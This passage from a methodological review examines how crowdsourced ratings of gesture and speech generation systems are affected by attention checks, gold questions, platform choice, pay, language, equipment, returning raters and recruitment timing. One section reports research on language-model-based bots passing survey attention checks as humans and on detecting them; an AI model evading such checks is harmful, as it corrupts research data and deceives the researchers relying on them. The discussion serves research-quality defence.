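| None | – | 0.886 | 0.426 | 27 |
| Message asking for care | 2 | 0.909 | 0.375 | 35 |
| Animal noises, immediate question | 1 | 0.897 | 0.411 | 30 |
| Animal noises, question at the end | 46 | 0.909 | 0.390 | 30 |

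A condition is one type of damage to the speech, and it counts as matching if the confidence intervals from the app and the laboratory overlap. The group that heard the message came closest to the laboratory, although it lost only two responses, and the group that lost 46 did no better. Each group that finished completed about 960 batches, so removing two could hardly have affected the averages. If the message helped, it did so by making people listen more carefully.

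The evidence for this effect is weaker than the report suggests. Deutsche Telekom describes the difference between 35 and 27 matching conditions as statistically significant (p = 0.023), but its test treats the control group's 27 as exact. An ordinary comparison, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The control group also did not finish all of its ratings, which would tend to make its scores less accurate however attentive its members were.

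No kind of trapping question made the app's results equivalent to the laboratory's. Nine of the 50 conditions differed significantly from the laboratory in all four groups, by about half a point. Many of these were recordings with the narrow frequency range of an ordinary telephone call. According to the report, possible causes include background noise, playback on phones and inexperienced listeners, none of which attention checks address.

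It is also uncertain whether the effect would carry over to gesture studies, where the message is an instruction with no appeal to the rater's conscience. Checks could make ratings worse if raters start watching for text instead of comparing the movements. Similarly, in survey research, Nakamura and Imai (2026) note in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that a check placed before an experiment can prime people and alter their later answers.

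### Who drops out

Excluding people who fail an attention check works only as well as the check identifies inattention. Nakamura and Imai examined this with data from a 2011 online survey in which 376 respondents read a news article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. The article emphasised free speech for some respondents and public safety for others. Respondents then said whether the rally should go ahead. The survey also included four instructed-response checks, one of which appeared to ask for the respondent's favourite colour but told them to select both red and green.

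Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check. The correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, whereas the same people would fail every check if the checks measured attention well. Correlations of this size would arise if, for example, 80% of respondents were attentive and passed each check 90% of the time, while the rest passed 20% of the time. About a third of attentive people would then fail at least one of the four checks. Raters in the GENEA studies failed far less often, perhaps because a message in the middle of a video is harder to overlook than an instruction in a block of text.

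The public-safety article reduced support for the rally by 36 percentage points among all respondents and by 40 points among those who passed all four checks. Nakamura and Imai's method, which allows for errors in the checks, estimated a 48-point reduction among attentive people. It assumes that one check's errors are unrelated to another's after accounting for attention and background characteristics. The confidence intervals for the three figures overlap, but the estimates increase in the order one would expect if inattention dilutes real differences and excluding respondents who fail checks only partly restores them.

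Excluding raters who fail a check is riskier when the experimental condition affects who passes. If one version of an article is duller than the other, more of its readers may fail a later check, and the people who remain in the two groups will no longer be comparable. The GENEA and BEAT2 designs largely avoid this problem because each rater sees several systems, so excluding someone removes their votes on all of those systems.

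The design does not protect against differences in taste between the excluded raters and those who passed. If older people missed more of the messages and also preferred calmer gestures, exclusion would favour systems that produce livelier ones. The published gesture results describe only the raters who passed, so they cannot show whether this happens. Publishing scores with and without the excluded raters would show whether excluding them changes the results.

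Some researchers treat a failed check as one piece of evidence among several. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of reasoning, eight people failed an instructed-response check but wrote thoughtful, relevant answers. The researchers kept all eight and included the check result as a variable in the analysis. This approach needs evidence of effort that clicks alone don't provide, such as written answers. It also gives researchers more freedom to decide whom to exclude, so they could choose exclusions that suit their results. A rule fixed in advance, like the one in BEAT2, prevents this.

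### Passing without judging

An instructed-response check shows only that the rater noticed a message. Someone who watches for text but otherwise chooses arbitrarily, without comparing the two movements, will pass every time. Gold questions come closer to testing judgment, but they can also fail badly.

Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, investigated workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who passed gold questions but rated other videos inconsistently. They invited 26 people with suspicious records to a new test. Fifteen passed the usual gold questions but failed when the researchers removed a clue unrelated to how the video looked, because they had been relying on that clue instead of judging the picture.

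The researchers then designed gold questions without the clue, which rejected 38.8% of submissions in another test. The participants who remained passed 97.5% of a second, hidden set of gold questions. To see how the screening affected scores, the study included videos with compression so light that viewers should not notice it. Participants compared them with the originals on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), so the correct average was close to 0.

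| Screening | Average score for lightly compressed video |
|---|---|
| No gold questions | −1.6 |
| Original gold questions | −1.9 |
| Redesigned gold questions | −0.1 |

Screening with the original gold questions gave a result further from the truth than no screening. The questions probably removed some people who were merely careless but kept those who relied on the clue. Because the people who relied on the clue did not vote at random, their votes created a large difference where none was visible, rather than simply pulling the scores towards the middle.

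Gesture researchers could build gold questions for human-likeness by pairing motion of very different quality. In the 2023 challenge, real motion had a median score of 71 out of 100 and the weakest system had 9, so few attentive raters would prefer the system's motion. Gold questions for fit to speech are much harder to build. Kucherenko and colleagues collected 1,766 votes on matched and mismatched real motion. Raters chose the right match 68% of the time, the wrong one 21% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. All these raters had met the attention-check requirement, but a gold question made from such a pair would have rejected about a third of their answers.

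### Automated respondents

Since late 2025, researchers have also debated whether attention checks can distinguish people from software. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated survey respondent based on a language model. According to his abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), it evaded a wide range of quality checks, including instruction-following tasks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

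Westwood's critics accept that software can pass attention checks but dispute how much this threatens real studies. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than operating undetected on a managed platform, where an automated account would have to build a credible history and evade systems that look for unusual patterns across many surveys. They also object that Westwood did not release his code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an opinion piece in Research Live, also calls attention checks the bare minimum and puts more trust in the platforms' own technical checks.

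The available measurements suggest that automated responses were rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey suppliers. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of these as probably not written by a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggested that they came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. Chatbots tested on the same survey did better than humans on nearly all measures.

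In a separate trial, the tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but it does not show how well the tool would detect other systems. Westwood declined to take part in the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial interest in the outcome and said that outsiders could not verify the claims without access to the tool.

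Checks that depend on watching a video have so far been harder for software to pass. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, cites a March 2026 experiment by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, while AI agents passed in 17% of 240 attempts. This is encouraging for gesture studies, where the check's message appears partway through a clip, but the figure may not hold for long. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the detection study, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

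If automated raters passed the checks, they could do more harm than people who click at random. Many accounts running the same model would probably share its biases, so their votes could favour particular systems and change the ranking. Resampling the raters would not reveal the problem, because it treats each account as an independent rater.

Some researchers now combine attention checks with other safeguards. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people on Prolific work with chatbots and rate them. The surveys included three attention checks, and the study's web pages tested for automated browsers. Before analysing the results, the researchers also reviewed every submission by hand, without knowing which version of the experiment each person had seen. They removed and replaced ten participants.

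## Recruitment: who the raters are

Attention checks screen only people who have already joined a study. Who joins depends on the platform and the researchers' rules about country, language, past approval, pay, equipment and repeat participation. Each of these choices could affect scores differently.

| Choice | How it could move scores |
|---|---|
| Platform | Changes the share of careless raters, and so the gaps between systems |
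| Country and first language | Changes leniency and taste, and whether raters can follow the speech |
| Minimum approval rate | Should remove careless raters, but also favours experienced ones |
| Pay | Changes who accepts the task and how hard they try |
| Hearing and equipment tests | Remove people who cannot perceive some differences, which may help or hurt particular systems |
| Letting raters return | Carries the same tastes into the next run and adds practice |

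Most recent gesture studies recruit on Prolific, but their eligibility rules differ. For the 2020 GENEA Challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues accepted residents of the UK, Ireland, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whether or not English was their first language. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022) kept the same six countries but required English as a first language. *DuoGesture* used 30 native English speakers from the UK, half of them women. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) required English as a first language and a desktop computer, while Milkin and colleagues relied on self-reported fluency. The BEAT2 protocol deliberately leaves recruitment open.

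Older papers often omit basic facts about their raters. *A Review of Evaluation Practices of Gesture Generation in Embodied Conversational Agents* (2021) examined ten studies of systems that produce only beat gestures, the rhythmic movements that accompany speech. Seven of the studies reported the number of raters, and four reported the raters' age and gender.

### Gesture raters online and in person

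*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko et al., 2020) compared three groups of 24 people who rated generated gestures. One group came to a room in Stockholm, one took part through Prolific and one through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers matched the Prolific group to the Stockholm group on age, gender, education and employment. They could not do this on Mechanical Turk, where the average age was 41 instead of 28.

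All the raters compared two versions of the same gesture system, one that used both the sound and the words of the speech and one that used only the sound. Each rater saw 15 pairs of videos from a pool of 28 and said which character moved more like a human, or that the two were equal. Another six pairs were attention checks.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their preferences (p = 0.77), in the time they spent on each pair, or in how much they agreed with one another. Every online rater passed all four instructed-response checks, while three people in Stockholm missed one each. The other two checks each showed two copies of the same video, and 32 of the 72 raters wrongly preferred one copy at least once, with no significant difference between the groups.

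A result like this can rule out a large difference but not a modest one. Each group supplied about 360 votes. Even if the votes were independent, a forced-choice comparison of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the difference between two groups' win rates. Near an even split, seven percentage points correspond to about 50 Elo points, and the leading systems in the BEAT2 results are closer together than that. The true margin is wider because each person cast 15 votes, so the votes are not independent. Jonell and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.95, but they calculated it after the experiment and do not say what size of difference it refers to.

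The study also compared only two systems, so it could not show whether the choice of platform changes the ranking of a longer list of systems. Its pairwise votes hide most differences in leniency between the groups. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* nevertheless justified recruiting entirely online by citing the finding that crowdsourced and laboratory evaluations do not differ significantly. That is a reasonable use of the evidence for a single challenge.

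### One speech test on two platforms

In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, a team at Cisco gave the same test to its own expert listeners and to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The test compared four codecs, which are programs that compress speech for transmission. Two were based on AI, including Cisco's own Webex codec, and two were conventional.

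Listeners heard 40 English recordings, averaging 6.4 seconds, processed by each codec. They rated these alongside the original and an "anchor", a badly compressed version that marks the low end of the scale. The experts worked in a quiet place with wired headphones and gave four to six votes per recording. The online listeners first had to pass a hearing test and a practice question. The researchers later removed anyone who, on more than a fifth of the questions, rated the anchor above the original or gave everything except the anchor the same score. They ran the test twice on each platform, several months apart.

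| Tests compared | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific, first run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Prolific, second run | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk, first run | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Experts and Mechanical Turk, second run | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prolific, first and second run | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mechanical Turk, first and second run | 0.99 | 0.94 |

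All five tests ranked the codecs in the same order. The correlations are a stricter test of agreement, because they compare average scores for each combination of recording and codec. Scores on Prolific were also close to the experts' in absolute terms. Scores on Mechanical Turk differed more from the experts', especially for codecs of medium quality, and clustered near the top of the scale. Scores became stable with about 15 responses per item on Prolific and 25 on Mechanical Turk, so Mechanical Turk is cheaper only if a response there costs less than 60% of one on Prolific.

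As a group, Mechanical Turk's listeners seem to have heard or scored some recordings differently from the experts, and to have done so again months later. Random error is an unlikely explanation for their lower agreement with the experts, because it should also have lowered the agreement between their two runs, which correlated at 0.99. A team that repeats a study on one platform can therefore get nearly identical results and still reproduce that platform's bias.

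The platform itself may not be the cause, because the Cisco team screened raters differently on each one. It required a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, but required English as a first language and no hearing difficulties only on Prolific.

### The same recordings with different listeners

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, varied the recruitment rules for the same set of recordings. They used 50 English sentences, each spoken by a person and by three speech-synthesis systems, and collected nine naturalness ratings per recording from each group of listeners. The workers in every Mechanical Turk group below except the first had an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

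| Listeners | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no approval rule | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, approval rule | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, US | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Mechanical Turk, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
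| Prolific, US | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| University students | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

VITS was the best of the three systems in all eight of these groups. The ranking changes that Chiang and colleagues emphasise were only in the order of the other two, and where FastSpeech2 ranked second, it led the third system by less than a tenth of a point.

The gaps between scores changed far more. Human speech scored 0.13 points higher than the lowest-rated system among Mechanical Turk workers who met the approval rule, and 1.31 points higher on Prolific. Listeners who guess or barely listen would produce the smaller gap. The general level of scores also changed, with UK listeners rating every recording type except human speech much lower than US listeners did on the same platform and under the same approval rule.

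The Prolific figures come from only nine people, who each rated all 200 recordings. The US Mechanical Turk group and the student group had 90 people each. The tastes of those nine people could account for a good part of the difference between platforms.

The listening test presented ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic recording, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half of the 90 workers who took it showed no consistent preference for human speech. The researchers admitted only the 29 who chose the human recording at least eight times. Someone guessing would pass about 5% of the time, so the test excludes most careless people. But it also selects people for preferring human speech, which contributes to the wide gap between human and synthetic speech in their ratings. Screening gesture raters with recorded motion carries the same risk.

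### Platform comparisons from surveys

Psychologists have compared platforms in more detail, but they used questionnaires. Their studies measure whether people read and answer questions carefully, which is a different skill from judging movement or sound.

For *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021), Peer, Rothschild and colleagues recruited about 500 Americans from each of five sources without quality filters. Both attention checks were passed by 69% of participants on Prolific, about 46% on Mechanical Turk and 22% on two commercial survey panels. In a second comparison, the researchers required an approval rate of at least 95%. Mechanical Turk participants still did worse than Prolific participants on attention and comprehension. Participants recruited through CloudResearch, a service that screens Mechanical Turk workers, passed more attention checks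 than Prolific participants.

Three of the five authors worked for Prolific, and *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) raised this connection when it disputed an early version of the paper. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), from two American universities, later reached a similar ranking in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. They found that people from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more checks and followed instructions better than students or people from Mechanical Turk or a commercial panel.

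In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) asked people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk how far they agreed with each statement in 27 contradictory pairs, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Careful respondents who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. This was true of 23 pairs on Prolific, but on Mechanical Turk 26 pairs had a positive correlation, probably because many people gave similar answers to one item after another.

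Filtering by approval rate did little to help. When Kay recruited only people with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, 26 pairs were again positively correlated. Common checks for carelessness excluded 61% of this sample, against 47% of the unfiltered one. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* gives a likely reason: academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers rarely receive the rejections that would lower their rate. The ratings of synthetic speech are consistent with this, since the approval rule left the scores of all three systems almost unchanged.

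Kay concludes that data from Mechanical Turk cannot be trusted, yet listeners there ranked Cisco's codecs in the same order as the experts did. This is partly because people who give every item the same answer create false correlations between survey questions, but in a listening test they narrow the gaps between systems without reversing them. Cisco also removed people who repeatedly gave identical scores.

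Cuskley and Sulik (2024) defend the platform on similar grounds, arguing that researchers are responsible for data quality. They liken recruiting directly from Mechanical Turk to hiring the first people who answer a classified advertisement, and recommend inviting back only those who did well in an earlier task. In their experience, adding this step to a screening service cuts unusable responses by a further factor of about ten. For gesture studies, it would probably improve data quality more than a higher approval threshold would, although it costs more and makes the pool smaller.

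### Pay

Low pay could attract raters who need to finish quickly and could make anyone less willing to watch a clip to the end. Prolific requires at least $8 an hour, according to Kay, while Mechanical Turk requires only one cent per task. Gesture researchers pay more than either minimum. The 2020 GENEA human-likeness study paid about £10.50 an hour at the median completion time, and *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* paid about £13.60.

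Jonell and colleagues suspected that pay had a strong effect in their study. They paid about $28 an hour, and no one failed more than one instructed-response check. In an earlier study of the same gesture system, Mechanical Turk workers earned $9 an hour, and 79% dropped out or failed most of the checks. But the checks also differed. Participants in the earlier study had to notice that the sound or picture was degraded and report the video as broken, while those in the later study were explicitly told to report it. That is much easier, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the higher pay.

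Researchers can also tie part of the pay to performance. In *Crowdsourced Multilingual Speech Intelligibility Testing*, Lechler and Wojcicki (2024) paid listeners more than $8 an hour on average and gave an extra ten cents per session to those who answered the most validation questions correctly. This works when an item has a right answer, but a bonus for agreeing with the majority about gestures would reward people for hiding unusual tastes, which the study needs to measure. None of these studies varied pay alone, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

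### Language and culture

A rater who doesn't understand the speech can still judge whether a silent character moves naturally, but will find it hard to judge whether a gesture fits the words. The closest evidence on how language affects ratings comes from a study of speech quality, *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*. Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020) played English, German and Mandarin recordings to native English speakers on Mechanical Turk and native German speakers on Clickworker. The recordings contained 12 combinations of background noise and distortion.

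Scores for recordings in different languages correlated at 0.97 or higher, so language hardly affected the broad ordering of conditions. Native speakers mostly rated voice quality higher than other listeners did, but ratings of background noise did not depend on language. When the German listeners judged voice quality, 8 of the 66 comparisons between conditions were significant in only one of the two languages, German or English. The speakers and sentences also differed between languages, which could explain some of these cases.

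This result would suggest that, for gestures, a first-language rule matters more for ratings of speech fit than for ratings of silent motion. The change between the 2020 and 2022 GENEA Challenges does not test this, because the systems, motion data and appropriateness task also changed.

Culture could have a larger effect, since people in different countries gesture differently and may disagree about how much movement looks natural. *SICAGE* (2026) introduced a system for generating gestures in Indian, Italian, Japanese and Turkish styles, and found that the best version depended on the style. The version raters preferred on every question for Indian gestures came second on most questions for Turkish ones, though the Turkish differences were not statistically significant. The paper warns that participants may not have known all four styles equally well.

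These results show that ratings vary with the culture of the gestures. To find out whether they also vary with the rater's culture, researchers would have to show the same clips to groups from different countries. The Stockholm experiment is weak evidence that nationality is not decisive. Its laboratory group included 16 nationalities and its Mechanical Turk group only three, but the two groups' preferences did not differ detectably. However, both versions of the system had learned from the same dataset, so neither had a cultural style that one group was likely to favour.

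### Hearing, headphones and screens

Poor equipment can keep raters from hearing differences between recordings, as well as add noise to their ratings. *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (Naderi and Möller, 2020) introduces a short entry test in which people compare pairs of recordings that differ slightly in background noise. In a laboratory, 19 people needed a difference of 12.4 decibels to hear it reliably over loudspeakers, but 9.3 decibels with their own headphones. Street noise in the room also increased the difference they needed.

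The researchers then tried nine versions of the test on Mechanical Turk, where 93 people rated damaged speech. With the strictest version they evaluated, the scores of those who passed correlated at 0.98 with laboratory scores and typically differed from them by 0.30 points. For those who failed, the correlation was 0.92 and the typical difference was 0.48 points. In one of the nine versions, however, those who failed did as well as those who passed.

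People who failed rated noisy recordings too high, presumably because they could not hear the noise over their own surroundings. They also rated recordings that were too quiet lower than the laboratory did. These errors would favour a system that leaves noise in the signal and penalise one that lowers the volume, so they could change a ranking no matter how many listeners took part.

Online listening can also exaggerate a difference. Lechler and Wojcicki measured how often Spanish speakers recognised the right word in clean recordings and in recordings limited to the frequency range of an old telephone line. The limited range lowered the score by 1.2 points out of 100 for 16 in-house listeners, which was not significant, and by 4.3 points for listeners on Prolific. The Prolific listeners had passed a hearing test and reported wearing headphones in a quiet place. The two groups did equally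 well on the clean recordings, so inattention alone does not explain the larger drop online.

In gesture studies, a rater's screen matters as much as their headphones. In the surveys by Peer and colleagues, 19% of Prolific participants used a mobile device, and desktop users gave better data on the three sites with enough mobile users to compare. A gesture study that admits everyone could have about a fifth of its raters watching on a small screen. Requiring a desktop computer is a simple remedy, but it excludes raters who own only a phone.

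### Raters who return

Using the same raters in two runs can make a study look more repeatable than it is, because they bring the same tastes to both. In the earlier invented example, differences in taste among the 30 raters gave each system's score a chance error of at least 0.11 points. With 30 new raters in the second run, part of that error would show up as disagreement between the runs, whereas the original 30 would largely repeat it. Returning raters may also remember particular clips or get better at the task.

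Cutler, Naderi and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing approach for subjective evaluation of echo impairment*, ran two tests of software that removes echo from calls, repeating each test on five days. In the test with one person speaking, every run had new raters, about 86 on average. In the test with two people speaking at once, raters could return, and each run had about 125. The correlation between runs was 1.00 in both tests.

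That agreement is weak evidence about returning raters. The two arrangements involved different listening tasks, and the paper does not report how many people came back. Each test also compared only four conditions, one of which was unprocessed sound, so a near-perfect correlation was easy to reach.

Lechler and Wojcicki made a more direct comparison by running their Spanish word-recognition test three times with the same telephone-quality recordings. Of the 150 people in the first run, 127 took part in the second. The third run had 150 new listeners.

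| Run | Listeners | Score out of 100 | Correlation with first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 91.2 | – |
| Second | 127 of the same people | 92.4 | 0.87 |
| Third | 150 new people | 91.4 | 0.86 |

Neither later score differed significantly from the first, and bringing back the same people barely raised the correlation. But shared tastes matter less in this test than in a rating study, because every word has a right answer.

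The published figures do not rule out a small practice effect. The scores are averages over individual recordings, and the same recordings tended to be difficult in each run. A rough calculation that accounts for this shows an improvement of 1.2 points for the returning listeners, with a margin of error of about 0.8, and a change of 0.2 points for the new listeners, with a similar margin. Such a shift would cancel out within a single run, but on a rolling leaderboard a mix of practised and new raters could affect comparisons between runs, particularly if experienced raters learn to notice faults that newcomers miss.

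## Time of day, day of the week and order of arrival

Online platforms usually fill studies on a first-come, first-served basis, so the launch time helps determine which eligible people take part. Timing could affect ratings because different people are online at different hours, and the same person may pay closer attention at noon than at three in the morning. How quickly a study fills could also matter, because one that fills within minutes admits mainly people who were already waiting for work, whatever the hour.

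We found no experiment that varied the launch time of a rating study of gestures, speech or video. Speech researchers have repeated tests on different days, but the raters mostly changed too, so those tests cannot isolate the effect of the day. The evidence in this section comes from online surveys and economic experiments, nearly all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It shows who was online and how carefully they answered questions, so we can only infer any effect on gesture scores.

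### Who is online at which hour

Arechar, Kraft-Todd and colleagues recruited 2,336 people on Mechanical Turk for an experiment published in 2017. They opened a session every six hours for one week and every three hours for another, and closed each one after 30 people had joined or an hour had passed. Participants completed a personality questionnaire and made decisions with money at stake, such as whether to cooperate with a stranger, give to charity or lie for a larger payment.

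Participants' decisions did not differ between day and night or between weekdays and weekends, although when the day was divided into shorter periods, people gave more to charity late at night. Night-time participants had less experience of online studies and were less conscientious and more neurotic than daytime participants. Weekend participants were also less experienced, did worse on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and more often failed questions about the instructions. Of these differences, the failed questions matter most for gesture studies, because a rater who misunderstands a question about how well gestures fit the speech may reward smooth movement instead.

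Casey, Chandler and colleagues (2017) studied 9,770 workers for *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers*. They found minimal differences between days of the week, but small differences by time of day that they considered important. As in the other experiment, people who took part later in the day were less conscientious. They were also more likely to answer on a phone, and of these findings, this one most clearly affects gesture studies that do not require a desktop computer.

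A smaller survey, *A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), seems to contradict both studies. It posted the same questionnaire at about 8 am and 8 pm every day for a week, with 50 places each time, and tested whether country, age, income, education or gender varied with the hour or the day. The only significant result was that the proportion of women varied from day to day (p = 0.03). Ten independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme about a quarter of the time even if nothing varied.

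However, the survey was too small to rule out modest differences. The researchers kept 247 usable responses from the mornings and 247 from the evenings, so the difference between a morning percentage and an evening percentage has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. People aged 26 to 35 made up 32% of the morning group and 45% of the evening group, but the test across all age groups was not significant. These results are compatible with the small differences in the two larger studies.

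Personality differences are more consistent when studies compare the extremes of the day. Moss's *Does It Matter What Time of Day a Survey Is Sent Out?* describes two studies by CloudResearch, a company that screens Mechanical Turk workers. In one, 6 am participants differed from 8:30 pm participants on every trait measured, though the difference in perfectionism was not significant. The other sampled people at 5 am, 1:30 pm and 12:30 am, with largely similar results. *Time of Day Selection Bias on Online Platforms* (Fordsham, Litman and Robinson, 2017) also found differences in anxiety and procrastination between morning and evening participants. CloudResearch sells tools that spread data collection over the day, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It is also unclear whether anxious people judge gestures differently from calm ones.

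According to Prolific, participant activity usually peaks in the late afternoon and early evening in the US and Canada, and in the afternoon and early evening in the UK and Europe. Fewer people start studies at weekends. These figures are counts of studies started, so they also depend on how many studies are open, and an hour with few starts may still have plenty of willing participants. Prolific says that researchers can collect good responses at any time, but gives no figures on quality by hour to support this.

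TurkServer's *Recruiting Large Groups*, a guide to running group experiments, reports that workers said they favoured mid-afternoon and late evening, but cautions that the time of day when they were asked may have influenced their answers.

The launch hour could also change the mix of nationalities in a study that recruits in several countries. When it is 9 a.m. in London, it is 4 a.m. in New York and evening in Sydney. If a GENEA study had opened then and filled within an hour, it would probably have included few Americans.

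In the speech ratings that Chiang and colleagues collected, UK listeners were much stricter than US ones. If a change of launch hour raised the British share of a panel of Britons and Americans from 50% to 80%, the three systems would lose between 0.2 and 0.3 points with those scores, and the gap between the best and the worst would widen from 0.30 to 0.44. This is only an illustration, because the two groups may have differed in more than nationality. Researchers can avoid such shifts by setting a fixed number of places for each country.

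### The same person at different hours

Attention and memory vary over the day. According to *Daily rhythm of data quality* (González Chapela, 2024), someone who sleeps from 11 pm to 7 am usually performs poorly at night and in the early morning, improves around noon, dips after lunch and does better in the afternoon and evening. People whose body clocks run earlier or later have a different pattern. Online raters choose when to work, so many may avoid the hours when they are least alert, which would weaken any effect of time of day on the ratings.

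González Chapela looked for such an effect in a weekly online survey of unemployed people in New Jersey, which collected 39,201 interviews from about 6,000 people in 2009 and 2010. Many people answered more than once, so he could compare the same person's answers at different hours. This removes stable differences between early risers and night owls. He examined how many questions people skipped, how long they took, how often they gave round numbers and how fully they filled in a diary of the previous day.

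González Chapela describes the evidence for an effect as "weak or nonexistent". People appeared to skip more questions in the evening and were more likely to finish unusually fast. But they chose when to answer, and someone who postpones the survey until the evening may have had a tiring day, which could affect their answers whatever the hour. He says a more thorough test would need instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses some outside influence on when people answer.

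Assigning the hour at random avoids this problem. In an experiment cited by González Chapela, Dickinson and McElroy had some people respond between 1 and 5 am and others between noon and 7 pm. The hour did not affect how well they reasoned through a problem in several steps. Watching a ten-second clip for faults requires a different kind of attention, but these results give no reason to expect large effects on ratings during ordinary waking hours.

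### Who arrives first

In the 2014 survey, the median response arrived 26 minutes after posting, although the task could stay open for hours. Workers on Mechanical Turk often sorted tasks by date, so a new study first reached people checking for one. Raising the pay doesn't necessarily attract a wider group. The Psychonomic Society's *Catching the same fish twice* suggests that higher payments brought in the most active workers sooner, leaving fewer places for everyone else. Larger batches reached more of the pool.

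Arechar and Casey both found that people who joined early in data collection were more experienced and tended to be more agreeable. In the experiment with 2,336 people, early participants also did better on the reflection puzzles, were more likely to understand the instructions and finished faster. In the larger study, they were older, more conscientious and more likely to have a full-time job. Casey and colleagues found differences by order of arrival within single batches as well as across the whole study, so changes in the pool over time cannot explain all of them.

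These findings suggest that the size of a study can affect its results for reasons other than sampling error. A developer who recruits 30 raters may get only the fastest and most practised people on the platform, while a challenge with more than a thousand raters has to recruit beyond that group. If the later arrivals follow the instructions less carefully, the larger study will show smaller gaps between the same systems.

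A similar problem can arise when researchers run a series of studies and exclude everyone who took part before, because the keenest workers take part first and are then excluded. Arechar and colleagues warn that people recruited later in such a series may answer less carefully, in which case researchers would need larger samples to find the same effect. For a benchmark that recruits several times a year, the risk depends on how quickly new people join the platform.

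### How the pool changes over months and years

Neil Stewart and his colleagues estimated this turnover from 114,460 tasks that workers completed for seven laboratories since 2012. In a post on the same blog as Arechar's account, they calculated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 Mechanical Turk workers, and that half the workers left and were replaced every seven months. If that rate held, about a quarter would be replaced between consecutive rounds of a quarterly leaderboard and 70% within a year.

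Turnover can affect scores when newcomers differ from the people who leave, as they sometimes do. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross et al., 2010) described a shift from a mainly American workforce to an increasingly international one that included many young, well-educated Indians. That shift took years, but the workforce changed much faster after the US government introduced social-distancing rules in March 2020, which led many people to look for work they could do at home.

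*Turking in the time of COVID* (Arechar and Rand, 2021) examined 15,539 responses from 23 studies run on Mechanical Turk between February and July 2020. After pandemic rules came in, participants did worse on the cognitive reflection test and were somewhat less likely to be white, Democrats or experienced on the platform. New participants accounted for most of the change. They were more representative of the US population than established workers, but less attentive.

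CloudResearch found that the demographic characteristics it tracked on Mechanical Turk remained stable during the pandemic. Aksoy, Chadd and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Changes of MTurkers During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that workers behaved differently from earlier ones in many economic tasks, even after accounting for changes in who they were. Both findings may be right, since a pool can keep much the same mix of ages and genders while its members behave differently, for example by becoming less careful. Two groups of raters with the same average age and gender balance may therefore give different ratings.

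Demand from researchers can change a pool too. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) report that demand for respondents on Lucid, a marketplace for survey participants, rose in 2020 by about 40% among commercial clients and 200% among academic ones. Suppliers struggled to find enough new people.

On a rolling leaderboard, a fall in raters' attention could make a leading system appear to lose ground even though no system had changed. If guesses rose from 10% to 20% of all votes, the measured value of a true 200-point Elo lead would fall from about 176 points to 154.

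Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. Researchers therefore cannot repeat the timing studies on the same platform, and nobody knows how well the findings carry over to Prolific. Anyone who wants to repeat an older speech test will also have to find raters elsewhere.

### Two systems in separate or shared batches

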